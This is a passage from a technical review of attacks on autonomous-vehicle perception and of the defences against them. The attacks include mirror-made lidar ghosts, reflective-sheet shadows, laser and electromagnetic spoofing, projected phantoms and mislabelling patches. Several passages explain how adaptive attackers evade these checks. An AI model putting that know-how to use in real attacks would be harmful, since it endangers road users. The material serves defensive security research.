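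The test was easy for the attacker because nothing moved. A mirror hides an object only from positions where it blocks the line of sight to that object, and an approaching vehicle changes position constantly. The mirror is also a solid obstacle.

### Checking for heat

The team also tried checking the lidar against a thermal camera. A ghost object gives off no heat, and in the thermal images the place where the lidar reported a car was as warm as the road around it. The mirror in front of the cone appeared as a cool rectangle on warm asphalt.

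On a hot day, however, an object and its background may have nearly the same temperature. Thermal cameras also tend to have low resolution, which makes small or distant mirrors hard to find, and rain or dirt can cover the lens. The team published example images but no detection rate or false alarm rate. Ignoring an object just because it gives off no heat would also be risky for a vehicle, since a fallen concrete block can be as cold as the road.

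### A shadow with no object

A mirror lying flat on the road produces only a shadow in the lidar data, but that shadow can make some detectors report an object that isn't there. *Invisible but Detected* (Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) demonstrates this with an attack called Shadow Hack, which uses a reflective sheet to send the laser pulses away from the lidar. This leaves an empty patch in the point cloud shaped like a car's shadow, and the detector reports a car there.

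In simulation, the attack succeeded almost every time at 11 to 21 m against PointPillars, a widely used detector, and at 8 to 23 m against another called SECOND-IoU. It never succeeded against PointRCNN, which classifies individual points and so has nothing to work with in an empty patch. The team then put a real sheet on a road and recorded 50 scans at each of five distances:

| Attack success rate | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m | 25 m |
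|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 0% | 100% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| SECOND-IoU | 0% | 98% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

The lidar stood still in these tests, and the team did not check whether a vehicle would brake. At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers the stretch from 15 m to 10 m in about a third of a second, so a lidar running at ten scans a second would complete only three or four scans. The simulations also used a low confidence threshold, counting any detection above 0.1.

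The weakness comes largely from the labels in the training data. KITTI's annotators marked cars even when other objects hid them completely, so 332 of its 28,242 labelled cars contain no lidar points. A detector trained on these examples can learn to report a car where there is a gap in the lidar points. The attack failed against versions of PointPillars trained on nuScenes and on a Lyft dataset, which label only objects that have lidar points. Relabelling KITTI in the same way also made the attack much less effective.

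For vehicles that keep a vulnerable detector, Kobayashi and colleagues propose BBValidator, which counts the points inside each reported box and discards the box if there are too few. It first raises the bottom of the box so that points on the road don't count. With a 5 cm raise, a minimum of eight points removed the false car from all 111 attacked frames. Without the raise, the minimum had to be 19 to do the same.

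With BBValidator, the detector's average precision (a standard accuracy score) for cars on KITTI stayed at about 77.3%. The check could still discard real cars, because about a tenth of the labelled cars have ten points or fewer, and a minimum of 19 points would discard any of those that the detector finds. In a separate test, high minimums occasionally discarded real cars, although a camera still detected them. An attacker who can add a few points can also satisfy the check easily. Ghosts from upright mirrors already satisfy it in many scans, averaging nearly 100 labelled points per scan.

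### Looking for the mirror instead of the ghost

MirrorGuard (Bouferroum et al., November 2026) is designed to find the mirror and then remove the points that came from it. It uses three physical constraints and works on the point cloud before any detector runs.

The first is the aperture. A straight line from the lidar to any ghost point must cross the face of the mirror. Let $\lambda$ be the distance along the beam to the mirror divided by the distance to the point. A point can be a reflection only if the beam passes inside the mirror's outline and $0 < \lambda < 1$. In the street corner example, $\lambda = 6/10 = 0.6$.

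Light can't pass through a mirror, so if the lidar places a point directly behind one, that location must be wrong.

The last constraint is that the mirror dims the echo. A pulse reflects off the mirror on the way out and again on the way back, so if the mirror reflects a share $\rho$ of the light, the echo has only $\rho^2$ of its normal strength. The recorded ghosts were only 0.14 to 0.17 times as bright as the background at the same distance. The mirror alone probably doesn't explain this, because a mirror that reflects 90% of the light would still leave 81% after two reflections. The reflected surface, the angles and the lidar's calibration also affect the brightness. Still, the darkness is useful for spotting ghosts. A randomly chosen ghost point was brighter than a randomly chosen other point only 13% of the time, which contradicts an earlier idea from Yahia's team to flag unusually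 bright points.

In each scan, MirrorGuard searches for upright flat surfaces 2 to 18 m away and collects clusters of points that appear to lie behind them. It then follows each cluster over time. The main test needs at least four observations, and brighter clusters need more evidence. The software holds back the points in the suspected directions for half a second and passes on the rest. The delay means that once it confirms a ghost, it can still remove it from the first scan where it appeared.

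The delay affects every point in the suspected directions, which could include points from a pedestrian walking past the mirror. In driving simulations, held points reached Autoware 0.73 seconds after the scan, compared with 0.13 seconds for other points. At 20 km/h, a vehicle travels 4.1 m in 0.73 seconds.

### Results on nine recordings

On nine recordings of Yahia's attack, MirrorGuard removed 96.31% of the labelled ghost points. Its precision, the share of removed points that had come from the mirror, was 98.30%. It wrongly removed 483 of 22.9 million other points. The aperture test alone removed slightly more ghost points, 96.8%, but its precision was only 58.4%. Adding the opacity test raised precision to 90.6%.

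The team also connected Autoware to CARLA, a driving simulator. Without the defence, the vehicle stopped for the ghost in all 20 drives. In five further drives with a car following, that car hit the vehicle every time. With MirrorGuard, there were no stops or crashes in the same number of drives.

For comparison, the team trained five published detectors to recognise ghost points. In the most favourable test, each learned from seven recordings, set its threshold on another and faced the remaining one. A harder test left out every recording with the mirror angle used for testing. The table gives the share of ghost points removed, followed by the precision:

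| | Similar recordings in training | Mirror angle left out | Trained only in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorGuard (no training) | 96.3% / 98.3% | 96.6% / 99.0% | n/a |
| LMNet | 98.4% / 97.2% | 50.0% / 97.9% | 3.1% / 2.9% |
| SalsaNext | 88.8% / 99.2% | 60.9% / 91.1% | 56.1% / 0.9% |
| WeatherNet | 70.2% / 62.5% | 23.9% / 43.5% | 0.1% / 1.5% |
| LightGBM | 55.8% / 34.8% | 9.3% / 7.6% | 21.7% / 0.9% |
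| PointNet | 47.8% / 43.8% | 5.5% / 5.4% | 32.1% / 0.7% |

LMNet matches MirrorGuard when its training data resembles the test, but does much worse when the angle is missing from that data. The dataset has only seven recordings from one site, so a larger one might close the gap. MirrorGuard averaged 59 ms per scan on an ordinary server processor, while every trained detector took longer than the 100 ms between scans.

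All nine recordings share one site, one lidar and one set of mirrors. MirrorGuard is not fully independent of these recordings, because the team set the limits of one of its alarms from the characteristics of Yahia's attack. Without that alarm and one other, it still removed 94.1% of the ghost points. There is less evidence on false alarms. In two real city drives without an attack, MirrorGuard removed nothing from the vehicle's path, but the drives total only 459 scans, which is less than a minute at ten scans a second.

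### An attacker who knows every parameter

Bouferroum and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the whole design. Such an attacker would most obviously target the darkness test by choosing what the mirror reflects. Reflecting a white car did not help, because its ghost was as dark as the others, so the team brightened the ghost points artificially. At about twice the recorded brightness, MirrorGuard still removed 89.3% of them in the real recordings and 81.6% in simulation, and the simulated vehicle did not stop. Without the darkness test, MirrorGuard removes 89.2% of ghost points in the real recordings, however bright they are.

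Another attack is meant to make MirrorGuard remove a real object along with a ghost placed next to it. In simulation, MirrorGuard removed at most 7.2% of a pedestrian's points and 1.2% of a car's.

An attacker could also make the mirror harder to find. When the team deleted three quarters of the mirror's own points from the recordings, MirrorGuard still removed 89% of the ghost points. The team reported no test with a mirror that returns no points. That case matters because the reflective sheets in Shadow Hack returned almost none, although they lay flat and the lidar saw them at a shallow angle. Yahia's tiles were mounted on a white board, which may have made them easier to find.

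MirrorGuard covers a single flat, stationary mirror that is large and bright enough to find and keeps the ghost in view for several scans. At 35 km/h it missed the ghost in two of ten simulated drives because the ghost was visible in only three scans, though Autoware's tracker hardly registered it either. MirrorGuard does not cover curved mirrors, moving mirrors or light that bounces between two mirrors. It also does not cover objects hidden by a mirror, so it would not have revealed the traffic cone. The tests did not include rain or fog, or dedicated runs near glass buildings and on wet roads, where ordinary reflections could cause false alarms.

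### Which rules a mirror can forge

A mirror can reproduce almost anything that a lidar would measure from a real object, including its shape, its density and the empty space behind it. CARLO relies on the rule that light doesn't pass through solid things, but it applies the rule to the ghost (the false object the mirror creates), which passes the check. MirrorGuard applies the same rule to the mirror and rejects the ghost because it appears on the far side of an opaque surface. An attacker using one flat mirror can't avoid this, so detection depends on whether the vehicle can find the mirror.

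Checking for dimming is weaker. A mirror can't amplify light, but the reflected object's brightness is unknown, and a bright enough object could offset the loss. Checking for an empty shadow is weaker still, since a sheet on the road can produce one without any object. The opposite rule, that a solid object nearby should return some points, detects the sheet but not the upright mirror.

When a mirror hides an object, the best remaining evidence is the mirror itself, which other sensors may be able to detect. Yahia and colleagues expect a camera to contradict the lidar in both attacks, but they did not test this. Ordinary mirrors also reflect visible light, so a camera mounted close to the lidar would record much the same reflection, including a car where the lidar reports a ghost. The thermal camera avoids this problem because glass is mostly opaque to the infrared light it detects, so it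 measures the temperature of the mirror's surface.

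## How do camera and lidar check each other?

A camera detector and a lidar detector each produce a list of boxes around the objects they detect. The simplest cross-modal check (one between different kinds of sensors) matches boxes across the two lists by their overlap in the image, as late fusion does, and flags any box without a match.

### Matching the boxes

Suppose a camera sits 1.5 m above a flat road, with a focal length of 1,140 pixels and its image centre at column 800 and row 450. The lidar detector reports a car 20 m straight ahead, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m tall. The car's sides are 0.9 m from the centre line, so in the image they fall $1{,}140 \times 0.9/20 \approx 51$ pixels either side of column 800, at columns 749 and 851. The roof is level with the camera and falls on row 450. The tyres are 1.5 m lower and fall on row 536.

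The camera detector reports a car between columns 744 and 856 and rows 446 and 538. The lidar rectangle lies completely inside the camera rectangle, so their intersection over union is the smaller area divided by the larger one:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{102 \times 86}{112 \times 92} = 0.85$$

With a threshold of 0.5, the boxes match. Now suppose the lidar detector also reports a car 12 m ahead in the left lane, and the camera detector reports a pedestrian near the right kerb. The left-lane car projects to columns 382 to 615, where the camera detector found nothing, and no lidar box falls on the pedestrian:

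| Intersection over union | Camera: car ahead | Camera: pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar: car ahead | 0.85 | 0 |
| Lidar: car in left lane | 0 | 0 |

The check therefore flags the left-lane car and the pedestrian.

A working version also has to prevent two lidar boxes from being matched to the same camera box, usually by choosing the one-to-one pairing with the most total overlap. It must also exempt objects that only one sensor could have observed. A roof lidar can cover a full circle while a single camera covers a fraction of it, and the lidar may return points from a car that a van hides from the camera. These exemptions prevent false alarms, but they also let an attacker place a fake object where the check doesn't apply.

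The threshold involves a similar trade-off. In the earlier calibration example, a one-degree error reduced the overlap for a car at 80 m to 0.13. With a threshold of 0.5, the car would cause two alarms because neither of its boxes would have a match. A threshold of 0.1 would restore the match, but it would also allow a ghost to match a real car that it only partly overlaps.

### When only one sensor reports the object

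When only the lidar detector reports the left-lane car, the software can recheck that part of the image with a lower confidence threshold in case the camera detector missed the car. This may find a dark car at night, but it won't reliably find one with a pattern designed to fool the detector. A single image also can't directly show that the space 12 m ahead is empty.

Lidar can provide more evidence about the unmatched pedestrian, because a pulse that returns from 30 m away must have had a clear path for 30 m. The pedestrian's feet are on row 564 of the image, which on a flat road puts them $1{,}140 \times 1.5/(564-450) = 15$ m from the camera. In KITTI, a pedestrian at about that distance returns 100 to 200 lidar points, so the software can collect the points inside the camera box and look at their distances.

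When the camera detector reports a pedestrian about 15 m away and the lidar detector does not, the raw lidar points in that direction can help show which is wrong. If many of the points lie at about 15 m, something is standing there and the lidar detector failed to recognise it. If they lie on the road or a wall farther away, the pulses passed through the pedestrian's supposed position, which suggests that the camera detector is wrong. If there are hardly any points, the lidar provides no evidence either way, perhaps because of fog or an attack that floods the receiver. Road points don't prove that the road is empty, because a mirror can put genuine road points where a real object stands.

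### LIFE adds stereo depth

*Seeing is Not Always Believing* (Liu and Park, 2021) proposed a defence called LIFE that compares camera and lidar data in three ways. It runs before the perception software and checks for faults and miscalibration as well as attacks. It needs stereo cameras, which capture the same scene from two positions, and a lidar with a wide field of view.

LIFE's object matching method compares the two detectors' results in the front view, much as in the example above. Errors from either detector carry over into the method's results.

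The corresponding point method avoids the detectors and works on raw data. It finds distinctive points in the stereo images, such as corners, and calculates their distance from how far they shift between the two views:

$$Z = \frac{fB}{\delta}$$

Here $f$ is the focal length, $B$ the distance between the cameras and $\delta$ the shift in pixels. LIFE then looks for a lidar point in the same direction at the same distance. With the 1,140-pixel focal length and cameras 50 cm apart, a point 10 m away shifts by 57 pixels, and a one-pixel error changes the distance by about 18 cm. At 50 m the shift is 11.4 pixels, and the same error changes the distance by more than 4 m. Stereo is therefore a good check on lidar ghosts at close range but only a rough one at long range. It also works only where the image has detail to match, and Hallyburton and colleagues note that the method produces few points.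 A ghost above plain asphalt could therefore fall between the matched points.

The sensor reliability evaluation uses machine learning to predict what a sensor should record, then compares the prediction with the actual recording. This could help detect a frozen camera, for instance, because the predicted scene would keep changing as the vehicle moved while the image stayed the same.

Liu and Park tested LIFE against naive spoofing. Hallyburton and colleagues agree that LIFE suits this kind of attack, because the attack creates ghost objects that don't match the camera data. But they argue that all three parts of LIFE fail when the false points lie in line with a real object, and they quote Liu and Park acknowledging a similar weakness. They assessed LIFE only by analysing its design, although they rebuilt and ran CARLO, SVF and Shadow-Catcher. They also criticised the original LIFE evaluation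 for not analysing how well the spoofing worked. If the vehicle's ordinary fusion would have rejected most of the ghost objects anyway, a high detection rate would overstate how much safety LIFE adds.

When stereo and lidar disagree, LIFE's point comparison doesn't show which is wrong. More cameras can help. Suppose a vehicle has a lidar and three cameras with overlapping views. If someone deceives the lidar, every pair of cameras still gives the same distance and only the lidar differs. If someone deceives one camera, the other two still agree with the lidar. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proposed a framework for both detecting an attack and identifying the attacked sensor in *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*.

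None of these proposals had become a proven product when Hallyburton spoke to Autonomous Vehicle International about the team's findings. Hallyburton considered stereo cameras a more likely basis for a reliable check, but said that "no software has been sufficiently validated" to decide whether stereo and lidar data agree, or what to do if they don't. In 2026, Khan and colleagues still listed the lack of defences that account for consistency between sensors as a research gap, which is an overstatement because LIFE is one such defence.

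### How much does ordinary fusion already reject?

Some fusion software acts as a consistency check without raising an alarm. In the detectors Frustum PointNet and Frustum-ConvNet, one network draws rectangles around objects in the camera image, and a second network searches only the lidar points inside each rectangle's frustum. A naive ghost on an empty road lies outside every frustum, so the software never examines its points.

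In 2021, Hallyburton's team used KITTI to test naive spoofing against four camera-lidar models. They copied the point patterns of half-hidden cars and injected 10 to 200 points. The attack success rate was generally below 5% against Frustum PointNet, Frustum-ConvNet and AVOD, and below 1% for some models. None of the models had an added defence. Stronger spoofing equipment should make little difference against the two frustum models, because they ignore any ghost outside the camera's rectangles, however many points it has.

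The fourth model, EPNET, remained vulnerable, which the team attributes to its high error rate even without an attack. Nearly 40% of its detections on unaltered KITTI data were false, and it produced 2.2 times as many false detections as AVOD. Both models merge features that networks extract from the image and the point cloud, so the general type of fusion doesn't explain the difference. A model that already reports many nonexistent cars probably needs little support from the image to report another.

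A design that resists ghosts can miss real cars. If the camera detector misses a car, Frustum PointNet does not search the lidar points on that car either. It treats every lidar object without a matching camera detection as false, which correctly rejects ghosts but is dangerous when an adversarial pattern hides a real car from the camera detector. Because the design also hides the disagreement between camera and lidar, the vehicle can't slow down as a precaution.

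Other fusion software gives more weight to lidar. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023), a later paper from Hallyburton's group, found that attacks on the camera alone have little effect on safety because fusion relies heavily on the lidar's 3D data. This reliance also makes attacks on lidar more harmful. An earlier version of that paper, *Partial-Information, Longitudinal Cyber Attacks on Sensing in Autonomy* (2023), tested Apollo 7.0, Baidu's driving software, with cyberattacks that altered sensor data regardless of the scene. The attacks caused emergency braking or a collision in every case, both with camera-lidar fusion and with lidar alone.

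This means that fusion's resistance to naive attacks depends on the model and the attacker. It does not directly contradict the result of under 5%, because a cyberattack can change data more freely than a laser can. A vehicle that relies on that resistance should at least keep the evidence of disagreement, for example by running a separate detector for each sensor and comparing their lists with the fused one. The 2023 work proposes something similar, measuring agreement between sensors and monitoring their data for asymmetries. Together with a different way of fusing tracks, the monitor significantly reduced attack success.

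### Projected phantoms

Attackers can also make the camera detect a ghost by projecting a picture. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) tested such pictures, which they called phantoms, on commercial driver-assistance systems. On a closed road, they projected a pedestrian onto the asphalt in front of a Tesla Model X with its cruise control set to 18 mph, and the car braked to 14 mph. In another test, a newer Model X stopped in the road after a stop sign appeared for half a second in an advertisement on a roadside screen. The team also got false warnings from the Mobileye 630, a camera-based warning system.

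A camera detector learns to recognise outlines, colours and textures, all of which a projection can reproduce. The detector's training images contain real objects but usually no projections labelled as false, so it doesn't learn to tell the two apart. A person can tell from the surroundings that a glowing figure on the road is a picture, but the detector has no equivalent test.

A projector changes the colour of a surface without changing its shape, and lidar measures the shape. If the phantom is on a wall, its points form part of the same flat surface as the wall around it. On a road, the contradiction is larger. Consider a picture that looks to the camera like an upright object of height $h$ standing $d$ metres away. Because the picture actually lies on the ground, it has to extend to a distance of

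$$Z_{\text{far}} = d\,\frac{H}{H-h}$$

where $H$ is the height of the camera. For a 75 cm object that appears to stand 15 m from a camera 1.5 m above the road, the picture has to cover the road from 15 m to 30 m. Lidar points inside the camera box would be spread over that whole distance. On a real object they would nearly all lie close to 15 m.

The tested Teslas had no lidar, but they had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which had no solid pedestrian to detect. The Model X braked anyway. Paganini (2020) reports the researchers' explanation that Tesla probably followed a "better safe than sorry" policy of trusting the camera even when the other sensors found nothing. A sensor that contradicts the phantom therefore helps only if the software takes the contradiction into account.

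### Detecting phantoms with the camera alone

Because the cars relied on the camera, Nassi's team designed a check that needs only the camera. GhostBusters crops each detected road sign from the image and passes it to four small neural networks:

- The context network receives the area around the sign, with the sign itself removed, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
- The surface network looks for textures that a real sign wouldn't have, such as bricks or leaves.
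- The light network examines brightness, since a projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one reflects.
- The depth network compares successive images to find out how parts of the scene move relative to each other.

A fifth network combines their results. The January 2020 version of *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020) used only context, surface and light.

The depth network uses the fact that nearby things move across the image faster than distant ones as the vehicle drives. Suppose a real sign is 20 m away and appears 200 pixels from the image centre. When the vehicle drives 1 m forward, the sign moves outwards by 10.5 pixels, while a building 60 m away in almost the same direction moves by only 3.4. A phantom sign on a wall 20 m away moves by 10.5 pixels, the same as the bricks around it. A real sign fixed to the wall does the same, so the system also needs the other networks to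 tell the two apart.

The team collected images of real signs by driving through a city at night, and of phantoms by driving past projections on nine surfaces. On 5,108 test images, GhostBusters caught 99.4% of phantoms with no false alarms, compared with 97.6% for a single network trained on the same task. The four networks complemented each other, since at least one disagreed with the rest on 90% of the images. Attacks on seven road sign detectors succeeded between 81% and 99.7% of the time without GhostBusters, and less than 1% of the time on average with it. Checking each sign took 1.2 ms on a desktop graphics processor.

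The team chose the threshold to produce no false alarms, so their absence is less impressive than it sounds. Even if all 5,108 images had shown independent real signs, zero errors would still be consistent with a false alarm rate of about one sign in 1,700. The test images also came from the same pool as the training images, so they may not show how GhostBusters handles an unfamiliar surface. The test covered only road signs, although one of the phantoms that made the Tesla brake was a pedestrian.

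Other teams published two more phantom detectors, PhaDe and DeGhost, in 2024, but flat pictures still fool camera detectors. *PHANTOM* (2025) used anamorphic images, which look three-dimensional from one viewpoint, to fool several detectors with different designs. One of them, YOLOv5, responded most strongly to the wheels and rear edges of the illusory vehicle, which suggests that it relied on familiar details without checking whether they formed a solid object. The paper describes existing defences as impractical, partly because training examples cannot cover every possible viewing angle. A lidar check does not need such examples, because the picture is flat from every angle.

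*Ghost Attack* (October 2026), a study of face recognition, interprets the 2020 results as a warning that cameras become easier to fool with realistic images as they get sharper, unless they have suitable defences. However, the cited experiments did not isolate the effect of resolution.

### Why signs and lane markings are harder

Lidar can expose a projected pedestrian because a real one has a solid body. It is less useful for a projected road sign, because a real sign is also a flat surface in the point cloud. Matching camera boxes to lidar boxes doesn't help much either, because developers commonly train lidar detectors to find only cars, pedestrians and cyclists, so genuine signs would have no lidar box to match.

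The raw lidar points could show whether the sign's outline matches the edges of a real plate, but KITTI's scanner puts only about two rows of points on a 75 cm tall sign at 50 m. At 10 m there would be about ten rows, perhaps enough to show that a stop sign is part of a larger screen, but a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h would then be only 0.7 seconds from the sign. Missing points don't prove that a sign is fake, because real signs can reflect little light. *Joint Camera and LiDAR Risk Analysis* (2023) includes such signs among its examples of problematic driving data. Lidar distance measurements also can't reveal a false speed limit projected onto a real sign, because the plate is in the right place and has the right shape.

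Lane markings are even harder to check because road paint is usually only a few millimetres thick, far less than the lidar's range error, so a real line and a projected one have practically the same shape. Power Systems Design's *Researchers Fool Autonomous Vehicles with Phantom Images* (2020) describes how Nassi's team used projected lane markings to guide a car on autopilot into the opposite lane.

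The strength of the lidar echo could help distinguish painted lines from projected ones, because road paint generally reflects more laser light than asphalt, and a projector doesn't change how the asphalt reflects the pulse. But worn paint can look like a projection in this test, and false lines made with paint or tape would pass it. A stored map can provide a separate check by recording where the lanes and signs should be. A stop sign in the middle of a motorway would conflict with the map, but so could the real temporary signs and lines at roadworks.

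## Can a fake object be caught because it breaks physical rules?

A plausibility test checks whether a detected object itself obeys physical rules, whereas most of the checks so far compare the object with something else, such as a second sensor, a map or the space behind it. A real car falls within a certain range of sizes, stands on the road and can't jump sideways, so a "car" that breaks one of these rules is suspect even if only one sensor can observe it.

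### Size, ground contact and speed

On a flat road, a camera can test size and ground contact together. For the camera in the earlier example, 1.5 m above the road with a focal length of 1,140 pixels, a pedestrian whose feet are on row 564 would be 15 m away. If the box is 129 pixels tall, the pedestrian's height is $129 \times 15/1{,}140 = 1.7$ m, which is plausible. If the box is 57 pixels tall, the height is 0.75 m, which could mean a toddler or a picture of an adult on the back of a van.

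The calculation is sensitive to the camera's angle. If the vehicle's nose dips by one degree under braking, the image shifts by about 20 pixels, and the 1.7 m pedestrian seems to be 18 m away and 2.1 m tall. Lidar avoids this problem because it measures positions directly. Software can therefore compare the bottom of an object with the road points around it. The software can also compare the object's position with the lanes, since a truck rarely drives along a pavement.

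Speed follows from two positions and the time between them. A box that moves 3 m between scans 0.1 seconds apart would be travelling at 108 km/h. Acceleration needs three positions:

$$a = f^2\,(x_t - 2x_{t-1} + x_{t-2})$$

where $f$ is the number of scans per second. This formula magnifies small errors. At ten scans a second, random position errors of 10 cm typically produce an acceleration error of about 24 m/s², far more than a car's brakes can achieve. An acceleration test therefore has to average over many scans, or it will flag ordinary cars constantly.

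### How many lidar points should a car return?

Suppose a lidar's neighbouring pulses are $\alpha$ radians apart horizontally and $\beta$ radians apart vertically. At distance $d$ they land $\alpha d$ apart sideways and $\beta d$ apart vertically, so there is one pulse for every $\alpha\beta d^2$ of a surface that faces the lidar. A surface of width $w$ and height $h$ then returns about

$$N \approx \frac{wh}{\alpha\beta\,d^2}$$

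points. Doubling the distance doubles both gaps and leaves a quarter of the points.

For example, if a lidar sends pulses 0.1 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, they land 1.7 cm and 7 cm apart at 10 m. The rear of a car 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m tall would return about 2,200 points at 10 m, 550 at 20 m and 140 at 40 m. The KITTI averages given earlier are roughly 40 to 60% of what this formula predicts, probably because other objects hide part of many cars and windows return few echoes.

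Multiplying an object's point count by its squared distance removes most of the effect of distance. For the average KITTI car, the product stays between about 80,000 and 135,000 from 5 to 50 m. A fake object made of 200 points at 7 m gives only 9,800. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) uses a similar correction on lidar scans so that a single density threshold discards fewer distant points.

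But a fixed threshold would also reject real cars. If a van hides most of a car 7 m away, the car may return no more points than the fake object.

### The density defence

Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Exorcising "Wraith"*, trained a network to handle such cases. They compared 1,000 real KITTI cars with 1,000 forged ones and found that the point density of the forged cars hardly depended on distance. Forged cars often had sparse points at close range, which was rare for real cars, but half-hidden cars made the two groups overlap. They describe the density of real cars as roughly inversely proportional to distance, but the geometry and the KITTI counts fit the inverse square better.

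The defence divides the space around the vehicle into columns, each 1 m by 1 m at the base. A small network receives the points in a column, including each point's distance from the lidar, and classifies whether the column contains part of a real object. It learns this from KITTI's labels, so it needs no examples of attacks. When the detector reports a car, the software counts how many of the columns overlapping the car's box were classified as real. If too few were (half or less at one setting), it removes the detection.

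Voting by column helps because an attacker usually optimises the ghost as a whole. A detector may accept 200 points arranged roughly like a car, even though no square metre of them looks like a bumper or a door.

The team tested three attacks on three detectors, with up to 200 false points and fake objects 5 to 10 m away. The defence removed at least 70% of forged cars in most cases, while the best earlier defence removed less than 30% with a similar loss of accuracy. On unaltered KITTI data, it improved precision (the share of reported cars that were real), for example from 75% to about 80% for PointRCNN. *Point Density-Aware Voxels for LiDAR 3D Object Detection* (2022) also used the relation between distance and point density to reduce false detections.

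In simulated drives with Apollo 6.0, the attack success rate fell from 54% to zero with the check, which added 9 ms per detection. Harsh braking fell from two of 15 drives to none, but that is too few drives to show much.

An adaptive attacker who knew the network's parameters did better. Using only 200 points against PointPillars, this attacker succeeded in 45% of attempts without the defence and still succeeded in 13 to 22% with it, depending on the version.

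### When attackers have enough points

Newer spoofers can inject more than 200 points. By 2023, a laser spoofer could inject about ten times the roughly 400 points that a real car 15 to 20 m ahead returns in KITTI. The simulations by Zhang, Panse and colleagues replay recordings of real vehicles as ghosts at that range, which preserves how density changes with distance. These ghosts have the right density both overall and in each column.

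Laser attacks are still harder at close range. In 2024, Guesmi and Shafique wrote that current attacks can cover a sector of about 10 degrees, which is only 1.2 m wide at 7 m, narrower than a car. But *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes an electromagnetic attack without this limit. At its maximum, the attack made a VLP-16 lidar detect a wall all the way around it, which does not look like traffic. With a finer signal, the attack could also make the lidar detect a pedestrian.

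Checking density is therefore good at exposing a sparse fake object nearby, but weaker against a dense one farther away. It is also little help when a real object gets the wrong label, as when a printed pattern makes the camera detector report a car as a person.

### Does the path fit the label?

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) proposed PercepGuard to detect this kind of attack. PercepGuard uses only the object's track in the camera images, not its appearance. The track is a series of boxes, each with a position, height and width. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary, predicts from the track whether the object is a car, a person or something else. If the prediction differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

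The team found that five frames were enough for a reliable guess, and gave this as 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. However, their driving videos had only five frames a second, so the evidence is for about a second of movement, much more than occurs in 0.17 seconds.

A network given only bounding boxes can miss some attacks. When a vehicle follows a car at 50 km/h, the car stays in the same place in the image, much as a pedestrian does in front of a vehicle that is barely moving. An adaptive attacker can then pass the car off as a pedestrian just by making its box tall and narrow. Adding the vehicle's own speed to the network's input mostly fixed this, because a "person" who stays 15 m ahead of a vehicle doing 50 km/h must be running at nearly 14 m/s, faster than any sprinter.

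The paper's headline figures are a 5% false alarm rate and 99% detection of adaptive attacks, but they come from different tests:

| Test | False alarm rate, per benign track | Detection, naive attacks | Detection, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real driving videos (BDD100K), boxes only | 5% | 99.6–100% | 86–99% |
| CARLA simulator, boxes and speeds | 8% | – | 99% |

In both rows, the detection rate is calculated only over tracks that the attack successfully relabelled. The version that caught 99% of adaptive attacks raised false alarms on 8% of tracks. Even a 5% false alarm rate would mean that one ordinary road user in 20 set off an alarm, and the number of false alarms per hour would depend on the traffic.

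The rates also apply only when the attacker controls just the camera. Detection fell to 85% when the attacker could also falsify the vehicle's speed sensor, and to 73% when the attacker could falsify the lidar's speed measurements as well. In another test, the attacker could alter more than half the image, as with a very powerful projector. The version without speeds detected 42% of these attacks, compared with 97% for the version with speeds.

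For the physical tests, the team drove behind a pickup with a television on its back, or projected patterns onto the vehicle ahead. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attack instances, or 96%. With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly be from 85 to 99%. In both missed cases, the television showed pictures of people and the vehicles were moving at only 2 mph, a normal walking speed. The team drove in a garage or on a street at night, because the television and the projector were too dim to work in daylight.

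*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by some of the same researchers, also reconstructs an object's parts and checks that they fit the label and move consistently over time. On average, the system detected 96.8% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 3.3%.

PercepGuard performed worse when another team tested it. In *PhySense*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) measured a similar detection rate, 95.9%, but a false alarm rate of 23%. Missing frames were part of the problem. When the detector briefly lost an object, the object seemed to jump, and PercepGuard misclassified some cyclists as vehicles.

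### Combining several kinds of evidence

PhySense is Yu and colleagues' attempt to avoid depending on the boxes alone. It first uses a neural network to estimate each object's position and dimensions in 3D from the camera images, then gathers four kinds of evidence:

- **Size.** The software looks up how often each class in a dataset has the measured length, width and height.
- **Texture.** It samples eight small patches of the object's surface, since metal and cloth look different up close.
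- **Behaviour.** A network trained on 13,857 labelled examples recognises actions such as turning left. Simple rules then remove any action that the measured motion rules out.
- **Interactions.** If two objects are close or on course to meet, the software applies rules for situations such as a vehicle giving way to a cyclist. Even a mislabelled car affects the driver behind it.

A conditional random field combines the evidence. This is a statistical model that chooses the labels of connected objects together, so that the label of one can influence the label of another. Each object is a node, and each interaction is a link between two nodes. Slightly simplified, the total score of a set of labels $y$ is

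$$E(y) = \sum_k \Big[\sum_f p(y_k \mid f) + \sum_b p_{k,b}\,w_1(y_k)\Big] + \sum_{(k,j)} w_2(y_k, y_j)$$

The first sum in the brackets adds the probability of label $y_k$ given each size and texture measurement $f$. The second adds the probability $p_{k,b}$ of each behaviour $b$ that belongs to the label, weighted by a learned $w_1$. The last term adds a weight $w_2$ for each interacting pair. PhySense chooses the labels with the highest total.

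Suppose a pattern on the back of a car makes the detector report a pedestrian. In this invented example, the object's size might score 0.95 for "car" and 0 for "pedestrian", its texture 0.4 and 0.6 because of the pattern, and its behaviour 0.8 and 0.1. The totals are 2.15 for "car" and 0.7 for "pedestrian", and a second car following at a steady distance would widen the gap. PhySense then raises an alarm and suggests "car" as the correct label.

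The team tested patches and projections on objects from KITTI, nuScenes and CARLA, following each object through a short video. They counted only objects that the detector labelled correctly without the attack and wrongly with it. PhySense detected more than 99% of these and suggested the right label for about 98%. About 5% of benign objects in nuScenes and CARLA set off false alarms, and none did in KITTI. Many errors confused cars with trucks, which matters little to a vehicle that would brake for either.

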